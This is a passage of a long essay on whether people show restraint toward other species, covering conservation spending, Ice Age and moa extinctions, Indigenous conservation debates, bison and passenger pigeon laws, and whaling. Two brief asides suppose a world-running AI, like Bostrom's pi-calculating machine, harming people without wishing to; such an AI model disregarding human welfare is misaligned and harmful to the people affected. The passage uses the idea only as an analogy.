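People also give up money for other species. The newest global figures, for 2023, are in the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026). The report counts $220 billion of public and private money for "nature-based solutions", which means protecting, restoring or sustainably using ecosystems in ways that also help people. This is broader than what most people mean by conservation, because it includes $66.3 billion of government money for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and further sums for wastewater and pollution control. The $82.2 billion that governments spent domestically on biodiversity and landscape protection is closest to the ordinary meaning.

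World output in 2023 was about $107,350 billion, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. The shares are therefore:

- Biodiversity and landscape protection: 82.2 ÷ 107,350 = 0.00077, or about 0.08%
- All nature-based solutions: 220 ÷ 107,350 = 0.0020, or about 0.2%

About $8 of every $10,000 that the world produced went to the narrower category and $20 to the wider one. The true shares are very slightly lower, because UNEP uses 2024 dollars and the output figure is in 2023 dollars. The numbers are also rough, because UNEP estimates how much of a government's budget benefits nature by multiplying each category of spending by a fixed percentage, the same for every country.

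UNEP also estimates that $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly harm nature, more than 30 times the $220 billion. That is 6.8% of output (7,300 ÷ 107,350 = 0.068).

The two sides of this comparison are not quite alike. Private investors and lenders supplied $4.9 trillion of the harmful total through loans, bonds and shares. UNEP bases that figure on ratings of how much pressure each kind of business typically puts on nature, and ignores anything a particular company does to reduce the damage. Some of the money went to renewable energy. A loan is also not part of the year's output in the way that a ranger's salary is, so the 6.8% indicates only the scale.

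The other $2.4 trillion is government subsidies, which are fairer to compare with conservation spending because governments choose both. Fossil fuels received $1.13 trillion, while farming and water received about $0.4 trillion each. Governments spent about 29 times as much on subsidies that harm nature as on protecting biodiversity and landscapes. They presumably did so to keep fuel and food cheap, without wishing to hurt wildlife. This offers little reassurance about AI, because Bostrom's pi-calculating machine could also hurt people without wishing to.

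Conservation budgets cover rangers and fences, but not the value of the fish and timber that people give up by not harvesting reserves. In a fertile reserve, those losses may well exceed the cost of running it. On the other hand, some of the spending brings in tourists or prevents floods, and by the strict test that part counts as prudence. The true sacrifice could be somewhat more or less than 0.08% of output, but it is clearly more than nothing, and an agent with no concern for other species would have little reason to make it. Much of it is also easier to bear than the area of protected land suggests, because so many reserves are on land with few other uses.

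Doing a good deal more would also cost little. Campaign for Nature puts the shortfall in funding for the 30% target at $75 billion to $150 billion a year, or 0.06% to 0.13% of world output in 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), developed countries also failed to keep their promise to raise at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, which is under 0.02% of world output. Delegates in Yerevan announced nearly $2 billion in new funding.

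## Did people spare other species before industry and wealth?

National parks, conservation treaties and paid rangers are all recent. If restraint toward other species comes from something basic in human nature, we would expect to find signs of it much earlier, among people who had no science of ecology and little food to spare. The evidence comes from the remains of large animals that died out as humans spread across the world, and from anthropologists who have lived with hunters and farmers in small societies.

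### Why the largest animals disappeared

Until about 50,000 years ago, most of the world had animals as big as those of the African savannah today. Giant ground sloths lived in South America, enormous relatives of the wombat in Australia, and mammoths in the north. Biologists usually define megafauna as animals above about 45 kilograms. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 were still alive in the year 1000, a loss of 81%.

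Researchers have argued about the cause for over 200 years, and two explanations remain credible. One is that the climate changed too sharply for the animals during and after the last ice age. The other is that modern humans, spreading across the world at the time, hunted them to extinction.

The dates of the extinctions fit human arrival better than climate change. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their megafauna between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, but losses in the Americas began only about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Extinctions occurred in Sardinia about 7,500 years ago and in Madagascar about 1,000 years ago. A worldwide change in climate should have caused extinctions everywhere at roughly the same time. Svenning and colleagues write that in regions where no earlier kind of human had lived, well-dated extinctions always come around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Losses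 were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, possibly because the animals there had a very long time to adapt to human hunters.

The size of the animals that died out also suggests that hunting played a part. Earlier in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended 11,700 years ago, changes in climate wiped out trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic but did not affect large mammals disproportionately. The later extinctions did, while plants and small animals suffered few losses. Hunters have obvious reasons to prefer big animals, and big animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can gradually reduce their numbers.

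The animals had also lived through similar climate changes before. The last ice age was no harsher than several earlier ones, and elephants or their relatives had survived repeated climate swings for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America. Mastodons seem to have been well fed near the end. Their tusks indicate that they matured at younger and younger ages during their last 1,000 years, which would be unexpected in starving animals.

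In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) mapped, country by country, the mammals of 10 kilograms or more that died out between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and tested whether human settlement or climate change better predicted the losses. Settlement predicted them strongly. Climate had at most a weak link, and only in Eurasia. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about 139 large species that survived, using the genes of living animals to estimate past population sizes. More than 90% of the species had declined steeply, and the declines followed the spread of people. Svenning is an author of all three works, so they aren't independent. But a different group, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues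 (2016), also rejected the climate explanation in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*.

The case that climate caused the extinctions is stronger in North America. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) roughly estimated how many people and large animals were alive at different times from radiocarbon-dated remains. If hunters caused the extinctions, large animals should have become scarcer as people became more numerous. Stewart and colleagues found no such relationship, but the number of large animals did correlate with the climate.

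Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, objected that dated remains are not a reliable guide to population in the period when many of the animals vanished. The objection seems strong, because the same data have produced different answers. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt explain in their 2022 reply that they had reused the datasets of Broughton and Weitzel (2018), who linked extinctions to hunting in three cases and to climate in five in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*.

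Humans were probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, with the climate contributing in some places. In Madagascar, for instance, *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) attributes the first declines in the driest areas to a drying climate and the final extinctions everywhere to the spread of farming and herding.

Ice Age hunters may not have known they were driving species to extinction. Suppose a region has 1,000 giant sloths, and hunters kill slightly more than are born, so the population shrinks by 1% a year. After 30 years, most of a hunter's working life, 740 sloths remain, and it takes about 690 years for the population to fall to one. Each generation could have lived through this decline without seeing anything alarming. The real extinctions were often slower still, and kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years.

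People can't decide to spare a species if they don't realise it is in danger, so these extinctions are weaker evidence of callousness than the death toll suggests. An AI capable of running the world would not have the excuse of ignorance. Ice Age people also seem to have admired their prey. Prehistoric artists often depicted the largest animals they knew, which Svenning and colleagues take as a sign of respect. That respect evidently did not limit hunting enough to prevent the extinctions.

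### The moa

New Zealand is a clearer case because people arrived so late. Polynesian settlers came in the mid to late 13th century and found several species of moa, flightless birds that weighed over 200 kilograms at their largest. Moa were extinct on the North Island by the mid-15th century and on the South Island soon afterwards, according to *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dates from the period. They had survived earlier changes in climate, including the end of the last ice age, but disappeared within about two centuries of people's arrival.

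Very few people were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa. In 2014 Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that the country's human population did not exceed 2,000, or about one person for every 130 square kilometres, before moa had disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. If so few people can exterminate a large animal, the lack of a link between human numbers and extinctions in North America is weaker evidence against the hunting explanation.

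Hunting may not have been the only cause, because settlement also led to widespread deforestation. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* models how people spread across New Zealand and finds that they probably occupied the North Island faster than the South Island, which fits with moa disappearing from the North Island first.

Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for the loss of the moa than for the loss of the sloths. Two centuries is about eight generations, so someone who ate moa regularly as a child would probably have noticed by old age that few were left. People may have proposed sparing the last birds, but any such proposal failed.

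### The "ecologically noble savage"

Newcomers to an empty country may treat other species differently from people whose families have lived in one place for centuries. In the later 20th century, many environmentalists and some anthropologists believed that Indigenous peoples were natural conservationists who understood and respected the species around them. The ecologist Kent Redford attacked this belief in his 1991 essay "The Ecologically Noble Savage". He argued that Indigenous methods of using the forest were sustainable when there were few people, plenty of land and little trade, and that nobody should expect them to stay sustainable when those conditions changed.

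The anthropologist Shepard Krech made the best-known case about North America in his 1999 book *The Ecological Indian*. John Mohawk, a Seneca historian, writes in a review of the book that Krech set out to discredit the use of Indigenous Americans as proof that humanity can live in harmony with nature. Krech did not want to replace the flattering image with a hostile one, and he calls both "ultimately dehumanizing" in a passage quoted in the *Journal of Ethnobiology*'s 2000 review.

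One of Krech's examples shows how respect for animals can fail to protect them. Algonquian hunters in northern Canada believed that the animals they killed would be reborn, as long as people treated the carcasses properly. They therefore believed they could keep game plentiful by killing as many animals as possible and eating them respectfully. Some hunters held that refusing to kill an animal that offered itself was an insult. Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, find this account persuasive, but they also cite Harvey Feit, who argued from detailed evidence that one Algonquian people, the Waswanipi Cree, deliberately manage their moose and beaver.

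Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux author, thought Krech's book proved that academic success now depends more on publicity and novelty than on "solid scholarship", according to Amerinda's *Vine Deloria Jr.s' Reaction to Sheppard Kroch's Book The Ecological Indian*. Amerinda also criticizes Krech for urging careful definitions but then taking about another hundred pages to define ecology. This criticism is fair, since much of the dispute depends on what the words mean.

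Some Indigenous rights advocates saw the criticism as an attack on Indigenous peoples' claims to control their own territory. Smith and Wishnie reply that those claims should never have depended on conservation. Modern states don't require other landowners to prove that they are conservationists, so it would be hypocritical to require it of people who are already poor and marginalised.

### What would a conserver kill?

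In 1993, the anthropologist Michael Alvard published a test of the idea. He accompanied Piro hunters in the Peruvian Amazon and recorded which animals they met and which they tried to kill. He then compared their choices with those of two imaginary hunters. One wants as much meat as possible for each hour of work. The other gives up some meat now so that there will be game later.

Suppose a hunter averages 1 kilogram of meat per hour in the forest and wants to get as much per hour as possible. The hunter meets a spider monkey and chases it, because a chase takes an hour and yields 4 kilograms on average, counting the monkeys that get away. The hunter ignores a small bird that would take half an hour and yield 0.3 kilograms, because that is only 0.6 kilograms per hour, less than the hunter would average by walking on.

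A conserver would ignore the bird too, and both hunters would shoot at a peccary, a pig-like animal that provides plenty of meat and breeds fairly quickly. But a conserver would leave the spider monkey alone, because a female has a single infant every few years and hunters can soon empty a forest of the species. Alvard therefore looked at slow breeders that were worth hunting.

Piro hunters pursued animals when it was worth the effort, even if the species was vulnerable to overhunting. Alvard's *Conservation by native peoples* (1994) describes a further test near the Piro village, where game had already become scarce. The hunters spent more time in better areas farther away, as they might whether or not they were trying to conserve game. But when they came across prey in the depleted area, they still pursued it.

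The Piro of the early 1990s were hardly an untouched society. In *Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the neotropics* (1995), Alvard reports that they hunted with shotguns and that their village of 250 people was growing by 4.7% a year, fast enough to double in about 15 years. He compared them with the Machiguenga, who hunted with bows and lived in a village of 100 inside Manu National Park. A smaller population with weaker weapons may kill fewer animals without holding back, so a healthy forest around a Machiguenga village would not show that its hunters were conserving animals. Alvard therefore needed to observe hunters' individual decisions as well as count the animals they killed.

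Other researchers who watched hunters in tropical forests got much the same results. Smith and Wishnie report that the hunters readily killed females and animals in their prime, and often responded to a decline in game by hunting more. Even so, hunters in many places did little harm. The !Kung San of southern Africa killed less than 1% of the local large plant-eaters by weight each year, when they could have taken 10% to 20% indefinitely. They fail the test for restraint, though, because hunting with the tools they had was such hard work that doing more of it wasn't worthwhile.

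### Taboos, closed seasons and sacred groves

Smith and Wishnie count a practice as conservation only if it protects a resource, species or habitat and is designed to do so. A custom that nobody planned would also count as designed if it had spread because the groups that followed it kept their game and prospered, even if those groups believed they were pleasing a spirit.

Many food taboos fit this definition poorly. In the Amazon, people often avoid certain meats while they are ill, pregnant or caring for a newborn, in order to protect their health (Luzar, Silvius and Fragoso 2012, *Church Taboos and Cultural Change in Indigenous Amazonia*). Some scholars have argued that such taboos help game survive. That may be true, but meeting the definition would require evidence that the taboos exist for this reason. The Kayapó of Brazil cut down trees to reach wild hives and leave some of the honey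 behind. This may help the bees recolonise the hives, but the Kayapó do it to placate a deity.

Closed seasons can also have motives other than conservation. Long before commercial hunters nearly exterminated the bison, the Cheyenne forbade anyone to start the summer hunt early, and their camp police beat offenders in public and destroyed their equipment. The rule was meant to stop one hunter from scattering the herd before everyone else arrived, so it helped the Cheyenne kill more bison. In the Kei Islands of Indonesia, villages restrict when people may gather trochus, a sea snail with a valuable shell. These restrictions seem intended to keep the profits for local people.

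Sacred groves come closer to restraint toward other species, because people leave the trees standing. But in two Philippine communities that Smith and Wishnie discuss, people left groves alone to protect themselves and their children from spirits they believed caused disease, and the benefit to the forest was a side effect.

Some practices do seem to count as restraint. Several peoples of the northwest Amazon avoid clearing the forest along riverbanks because fish depend on it, and they give up farmland by doing so. The people of the Pacific island of Tikopia kept their use of food within sustainable limits for many centuries. Their chiefs strictly controlled fishing, and they limited their population through celibacy, abortion, infanticide and forced emigration. But the first settlers cut down much of the forest, and at least six species of bird disappeared. The Tikopians eventually preserved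 an island-wide orchard rather than the original forest.

Such cases are rare in the anthropological record. In a survey of 122 societies, only 5% of the descriptions mentioned people holding back when harvesting. Smith and Wishnie found that most examples of deliberate conservation involve plants or habitats, and very few involve large game. They think this is because animals move. A hunter who spares a monkey usually leaves it for the next hunter, so holding back makes sense only if a group can keep outsiders away and punish members who cheat.

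People may have shown restraint even where no one recorded it. Most anthropologists weren't looking for it, and it is much easier to show that people depleted a species than that they meant to preserve one.

The riverbank forests of the Amazon, like the young trout in the imaginary lake, pass Smith and Wishnie's test for conservation but don't count as restraint. Other cases can count as restraint but not as conservation. On the Pacific island of Niue, people close areas temporarily with a ban called a *fono*, or for longer with a *tapu*, which recognises a place or resource as sacred. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, quotes a national plan that compares this sacredness to a "life force". An islander who obeys a *tapu* out of reverence for the place shows restraint, because they are giving something up for a reason other than personal gain, even if the ban has no measurable effect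 on any species. Obeying only for fear of punishment doesn't count as restraint, but it looks the same from the outside, and the older records seldom contain enough about people's motives to distinguish the two.

### Indigenous lands today

Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024), in *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*, found no support for the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous peoples' territories, which United Nations agencies, conservation groups and scientists had repeated for about twenty years. They traced the claim through 348 documents, including 186 peer-reviewed articles, and found that it first appeared in a 2002 UN report. The most likely source is a 2001 encyclopedia chapter, which estimated that Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80% of the world's ecoregions, the large natural zones ecologists use to divide up land. An influential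 World Bank report cited a different source, which reported only that seven communities in the Philippines had kept over 80% of their original species-rich forest.

No better figure can replace the 80% one, because biodiversity doesn't come in units that can be counted and mapped, and millions of species haven't been scientifically described. Three of the article's authors are Indigenous, and all of them worried that a false number would discredit a good cause. Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepted the research but found *Nature*'s headline for it unhelpful: "No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories".

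The evidence that does exist is still impressive. A 2018 analysis cited by Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues found that Indigenous peoples manage or hold rights over more than a quarter of the world's land, including at least 37% of the land that remains in a natural state. More than a third of the world's intact forest is on their land. The most useful studies compare Indigenous lands with protected areas matched for habitat and location. They find that the Indigenous lands have at least as many species, fewer invasive species and a similar share of their habitat remaining.

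Remoteness may help keep both kinds of land wild, but it doesn't explain why Indigenous lands do as well as reserves in similar places. People can evidently live in and off a place for a very long time without ruining it. These comparisons don't show why, because low population and little trade would produce the same result as a conservation ethic, and so would a community's determination to keep loggers off land it needs.

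Smith and Wishnie suspect that protecting biodiversity for its own sake is an idea of city-dwellers in industrial societies, and foreign to people who live off the land. That is probably too sweeping, given how little anyone recorded about motives. But the hunters who killed the last moa were as intelligent as people today and presumably had the same capacity for tenderness toward animals, so these traits are not enough to produce restraint. People also had to be able to live without the animals they spared, and to stop their neighbours from taking them. And they had to know that a species could die out. European naturalists did not generally accept this until around 1800, and an Algonquian hunter who expected every beaver to be reborn had no reason to spare one.

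## Did the loss of the bison and the passenger pigeon create conservation law?

In the 1860s, millions of bison still lived on the Great Plains of North America, and flocks of passenger pigeons could take days to pass over a town in the eastern forests. By 1890 both were nearly gone from the wild. The extinction of the moa left no record of any debate, but Americans destroyed these animals in full view of newspapers, naturalists and Congress. By 1918 they had passed some of the strongest wildlife laws of the time. The common conclusion that the losses taught Americans restraint is partly right, but the laws did little for either animal until nobody could make much money from killing it.

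### Who killed the bison?

North America had perhaps 25 to 30 million bison in the 16th century. Settlers took more than a century to clear them from the land east of the Mississippi, and by 1865 some 10 to 15 million remained, mostly on the Great Plains. Hunters destroyed the southern herd between about 1871 and 1879, and the northern herd by about 1883. A few years later, fewer than 100 wild bison survived in the Plains states.

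The economist M. Scott Taylor argues in *Buffalo Hunt* (2011) that the slaughter of the bison began with an invention in European tanneries, though people usually blame the army or the railways. Until about 1870, nobody had a cheap way of turning bison hides into leather. Hunters sold the meat, which often spoiled on the way to market, or the thick winter coats, which people used as robes. Then tanners in England and Germany learned to make the hides into tough leather, which was good for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines. Summer hides, which had been worthless, now earned hunters almost $3 each.

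A typical crew had one shooter, two skinners and a cook. By Taylor's figures, a good shooter who killed 60 bison a day for 25 days, at $3 each, would bring in $4,500 a month before the cost of wagons and ammunition. Together, the four men could have earned about $200 a month in other work. The price of hides hardly moved, because bison leather could replace cattle leather in many uses and, even in the peak year, bison made up only 3% to 4% of the world's hide exports. Normally, a glut of hides would have lowered the price and sent some of the hunters home.

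American trade records did not separate bison hides from cattle hides, so Taylor estimated bison exports by subtraction. In 1870, before the bison trade began, all exported hides must have come from cattle, and they equaled about 1% of the cattle slaughtered. In 1886, after the trade had ended, the share was 1.7%. Taylor assumed that the share for cattle rose steadily in between and counted any exported hides above that share as bison. This gives about 6 million exported bison hides, or nearly 9 million bison killed, allowing for waste. A separate estimate from British and French import records gives over 3.5 million bison hides for those two countries. The totals are rough, but both methods show the trade surging in the early 1870s and peaking around 1875, as Taylor's explanation predicts.

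The case against the army relies heavily on motive. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make the Plains nations depend on farming. The most famous evidence is a speech in which General Philip Sheridan supposedly told Texas legislators to let the hunters finish killing off the bison. In *What really happened to America's National Mammal*, the historian Dan Flores calls the speech a fabrication. It comes from a 1907 memoir by John Cook, a former hide hunter who had good reason to want the killing to look patriotic. Flores adds that in 1879 Sheridan tried to get market hunters removed from Indian lands. Nobody has found secret orders to exterminate the bison, and Taylor points out that in the known cases, soldiers killed tens or hundreds of animals at a time.

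The army still mattered in the north, where hide hunting was extremely dangerous until soldiers defeated the Sioux. The northern hunt peaked in 1881 or 1882, soon after Sitting Bull surrendered. Government officials also welcomed the loss of the bison, so the government was unlikely to try very hard to prevent it.

Railways carried a lot of hides, but the Union Pacific had crossed bison country by 1867, several years before the slaughter began. Drought probably did more damage than Taylor allows. Flores thinks a drier climate may have cut the number of bison the plains could feed by 40% to 60%, while horses competed for the grass and cattle may have brought new diseases. This could explain why there were 10 to 15 million bison in 1865 rather than 30 million, but not why most of the rest died in little more than a decade. In Canada, though, Native and Métis hunters supplying meat and robes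 had destroyed a smaller herd by 1879 without the hide trade, so the American bison might well have disappeared eventually even if European tanners had never found a use for their hides.

### A bird that needed crowds

The passenger pigeon looked much harder to exterminate. There were three to five billion, about a quarter of all the land birds in North America, according to Blockstein and Tordoff's *Gone forever*. They ate acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts, which are plentiful in different places each year, so a colony rarely nested in the same place two years in a row. This made hunts hard to plan until hunters could learn by telegraph where the pigeons had settled, travel there by rail, and send barrels of dead birds back to the cities. At the height of the trade, about 1,000 people hunted pigeons professionally. Professional and local hunters may have killed up to 10 million birds at a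 single nesting at Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878.

Pigeons in a colony were safe because there were far more of them than the local predators could eat. Suppose the hawks and foxes in a district can eat 50,000 chicks in a season. If each pair has one chick, a colony of 10 million pairs loses 0.5% of its young, while a colony of 60,000 pairs loses 83%. Once hunting had made the colonies small enough, ordinary predators could cause much of the remaining decline.

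Hunters also knocked chicks out of their nests with poles and set fire to the trees, and the shooting drove adults to abandon their eggs. Blockstein and Tordoff think these breeding failures did more harm than killing adults did. For about 20 years, or twice a pigeon's lifetime, old birds died and few young ones replaced them. That would help explain why the extinction seemed so abrupt, since a flock of adults can look healthy for years after it has stopped raising young. The last known attempt to form a colony was in 1887. The last captive pigeon, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

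Farmers were clearing the pigeons' forests during the same period, so Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, compared the effects of forest loss and hunting by running 6,000 versions of a population model. The species fell to 1,000 females in only 467 versions, all of which included commercial hunting. Forest loss made little difference to which of these came closest to extinction. But most versions with commercial hunting never came close to it, and Stanton concludes that a less wasteful trade could have continued without wiping out the birds. Hunters therefore had a financial reason to leave the nests alone.

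Geneticists disagree about whether the passenger pigeon was already vulnerable. *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* infers from old DNA that the bird's numbers had long fluctuated. In *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) attribute its low genetic diversity to natural selection in a very large population, and reject the idea that unstable numbers contributed to the extinction.

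### The laws that came in time and failed

Some politicians tried to limit the killing of bison while the animals were still plentiful. Montana's territorial legislature set a hunting season in 1872, according to Montana History Revealed (2016). William Hornaday's *The Extermination of the American Bison* (1889) traces the progress of a federal bill that Congressman Fort of Illinois introduced in 1874. The bill would have banned everyone except Indians from killing female bison in the Territories, the parts of the West that were not yet states. People could still have killed as many males as they could eat or sell.

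Supporters of the bill complained of wanton cruelty, but they also often argued that bison were useful. General Hazen valued a bison at about $20 as food, so a hunter who took the hide and left the meat was wasting most of the animal. Opponents replied that the Indians would never become "civilized" while they had bison to hunt. Both houses passed the bill, but President Grant did not sign it before the session ended, and it lapsed.

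The bill would have done little for the southern herd, because much of the killing was in Kansas and Texas, which were already states. It might have saved bison in the north. The northern herd was still flourishing in 1876, when the House passed the same bill again and a Senate committee let it die.

States did pass laws to protect the passenger pigeon, but they barely enforced them. Michigan banned netting within two miles of a nesting area but made few arrests, according to *Passenger Pigeons Wiped Out Near Petoskey*.

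The federal government could limit hunting when it had a reason to. On Alaska's Pribilof Islands, it allowed a company to take up to 100,000 fur seals a year in return for $55,000 in rent and $2 a skin, or $255,000 at the full quota. This was prudent management, like throwing back young trout. A few islands were also much easier to police than the Great Plains, though Taylor thinks a tax on bison hides, collected at the main ports, could have worked.

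### The laws that came later and worked

By 1894 the last wild bison in the United States lived in Yellowstone National Park, where soldiers could expel poachers but there was no law for punishing them. That March the soldiers caught a man named Edgar Howell with bison he had just killed. George Bird Grinnell, a naturalist, publicised the case in *Forest and Stream*, the sporting magazine he edited. Grinnell and Theodore Roosevelt had founded the Boone and Crockett Club, a group of wealthy big-game hunters that lobbied for a law. Congress passed one within two months, making poaching in the park punishable by fines and prison.

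John Lacey, the Iowa congressman behind that law, also gave his name to the Lacey Act of 1900, which made it a federal crime to carry illegally killed game across state lines. Pigeon hunters had largely evaded state game laws by shipping barrels of birds out by train, and the act closed that gap. Lacey cited the pigeon's disappearance in arguing for the bill. His supporters included sport hunters who wanted to put market hunters out of business, and the Audubon societies, bird-protection groups that opposed the trade in feathers for hats. Farmers also stood to benefit, because birds eat insects that damage crops.

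Congress extended federal protection to migratory birds in 1913, but two courts ruled that it had no power to do so. To overcome this obstacle, supporters turned to a treaty, which the United States signed in 1916 with Britain, acting for Canada. Congress put the treaty into effect with the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918. Gun and ammunition makers financed one of the campaign's backers, a game protection association, presumably because they sold less when there was little to hunt. The treaty's stated purpose was to preserve birds "either useful to man or ... harmless". It banned the hunting of insect-eating birds and set limited seasons for ducks and geese.

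Nostalgia also played a part, especially in the bison's case. Taylor writes that nearly all the important early conservationists had seen the slaughter. Hornaday went to Montana in 1886 to shoot some of the last wild bison for a museum display, and later led the American Bison Society. Men like Roosevelt associated the bison with the frontier, which they believed had formed the national character. By the time the government put a bison on the nickel in 1913, the animal was no longer a source of food for people resisting the army.

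### Did the losses cause the laws?

Hunters shipped the last bison hides east in 1884, ten years before the Yellowstone law. The Lacey Act came 13 years after the last known pigeon colony, and the pigeon had been extinct for two years by the time of the treaty. By then people had very little to gain from killing either animal, so protecting them hardly counted as restraint. A poacher could still sell a bison head as a trophy, but the hide industry was gone and the government no longer had a military reason to want the herds destroyed. This kind of protection offers little reassurance to a weaker species, because it has to survive until the stronger one has little to gain from killing it.

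The losses may have shocked people into acting, or they may have weakened opposition to conservation laws, since traders with no animals left to sell had no reason to lobby. The timing fits both explanations equally well, and both effects were probably at work.

Other cases suggest that a collapse isn't enough to produce a law. The disappearance of bison east of the Mississippi led to no federal protection. The loss of the Rocky Mountain locust, last seen alive in 1902, also led to none, though its swarms had been at least as spectacular as the pigeon's flocks. Farmers were glad to be rid of it because it had eaten their crops. A collapse wasn't strictly necessary either. Congress voted to protect bison in 1874, when there were still millions, and the seal quota was in place while sealing was profitable.

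The better evidence that the losses mattered comes from the protection of other animals. Market hunters were still selling ducks and shorebirds in 1900, and egret plumes were worth more than their weight in gold. The new laws cut the income of people who still profited from this trade, and campaigners could point to the pigeon as an example of what would happen if Congress did nothing. Some of the women who led the boycott of feathered hats objected to the cruelty of the trade, a motive that meets the strict test for restraint. However, the people who secured protection for most of the ducks wanted to hunt them later.

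### The bison today

Commerce also helped save the bison. As they became scarce, several ranchers caught and bred them, and Taylor thinks these private herds probably kept the species from extinction until federal protection arrived. Despite the law, the Yellowstone herd fell to about two dozen animals in 1902, and the park bought bison from private owners to rebuild it. In 1909 the government set aside more than 18,000 acres of the Flathead Indian Reservation in Montana as the National Bison Range, without the consent of the tribes who lived there. It returned the land only after Congress passed a law in 2020.

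North America now has very roughly 20,000 plains bison in conservation herds, less than a tenth of one percent of the original number, and about 400,000 that ranchers raise as livestock. So around 95% of these bison are alive because people want to sell them, usually as meat. Even many of the conservation herds live behind fences.

Yellowstone has about 5,000 bison. In hard winters, many of them walk down into Montana to find grass. Ranchers there worry that the bison will infect cattle with brucellosis, a disease that causes miscarriages. In some winters, hunters and government agencies have killed more than a thousand of the bison that left the park.

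## Why did most countries stop commercial whaling?

Whales were harder to protect than American bison, which the United States could have saved on its own, because whales swim through international waters and ships from many countries hunted them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body that regulates whaling, voted to suspend all commercial hunts, and the suspension is still in force. It is probably the best-known case of governments agreeing to leave a valuable animal alone. How much restraint this took depends on how valuable whales still were by then, and to whom.

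### Nearly three million whales

For most of history, the largest and fastest whales were safe because nobody could catch them. That changed in the 1860s, when the Norwegian Svend Foyn developed a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon from a motorised boat. In the 1920s, whalers began to use factory ships with a stern ramp, so they could haul up whales and process them in the open ocean. Whale oil also gained new uses, as Holt explains in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. From 1905, manufacturers could harden it for soap and food. During the First World War, it was the main source of glycerine for explosives, and by 1929 manufacturers could make it into a tasteless margarine.

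In 2014, Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko published the first count of whales killed by industrial whaling over the whole twentieth century. Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 2.05 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the summary in Clapham's *New paper on global whaling totals*. Fin whales (874,068) and sperm whales (761,523) made up more than half of the total. As one species became scarce, whalers moved on to another. They killed almost 30,000 blue whales in the peak season of 1930–31. In 1970, Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* reported estimates of 600 to 3,000 blue whales left.

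### Early quotas

The first quotas protected the price of whale oil. In 1930–31 the Antarctic fleets produced so much that the price fell sharply. The companies responded by agreeing to limit their catches, which fell by about a third. Holt writes that whalers usually presented such deals as conservation, but that the aim was to keep profits high and exclude newcomers.

The companies counted their catch in "blue whale units". One blue whale yielded about 110 barrels of oil and a fin whale about half as much, so two fin whales counted the same as one blue. Antarctic quotas were set in these units until 1972. They limited the total catch but not the catch of any one species, so a quota of 10,000 units would not by itself have stopped the fleets from killing the last 10,000 blue whales.

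In 1946, 15 countries signed the convention that set up the commission. The convention's stated purpose was to conserve whales and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The aim was prudent management, but the commission failed to achieve it. It set catch limits far above what scientists suggested, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*, which describes the early commission as a "whalers' club".

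The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ignored it for about 30 years. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the Soviet catches in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, using declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left a third of them out of their reports to the commission. In the Antarctic, they reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but actually killed 48,721. In early 1958, a single fleet killed 1,500 humpbacks in less than a month. According to a Soviet report from the time, only the crews' ability to process the carcasses limited that season's catch.

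The false records also caused harm by misleading the commission. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and recorded them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it reduced the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which whalers had in fact already depleted.

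Neither Soviet nor Western whalers had aims that protected the whales. Soviet crews were trying to meet production targets, which state planners often set without regard to how many whales there were, while Western companies were trying to make money.

### Why an owner might kill every whale

Whales had no owner, so a captain who spared one was leaving it for a rival. But this may not fully explain the overhunting. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a company that owned every whale in the sea might not look after them as a farmer looks after a breeding herd.

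Suppose a company owns 10,000 whales and makes a profit of $10,000 on each one it kills. The population grows by 3% a year, so the company can kill 300 whales a year forever and earn $3 million a year. If it kills all 10,000 at once and invests the $100 million at 8%, it earns $8 million a year forever. A company that cares only about profit will therefore kill them all, because the whale population grows more slowly than the invested money would.

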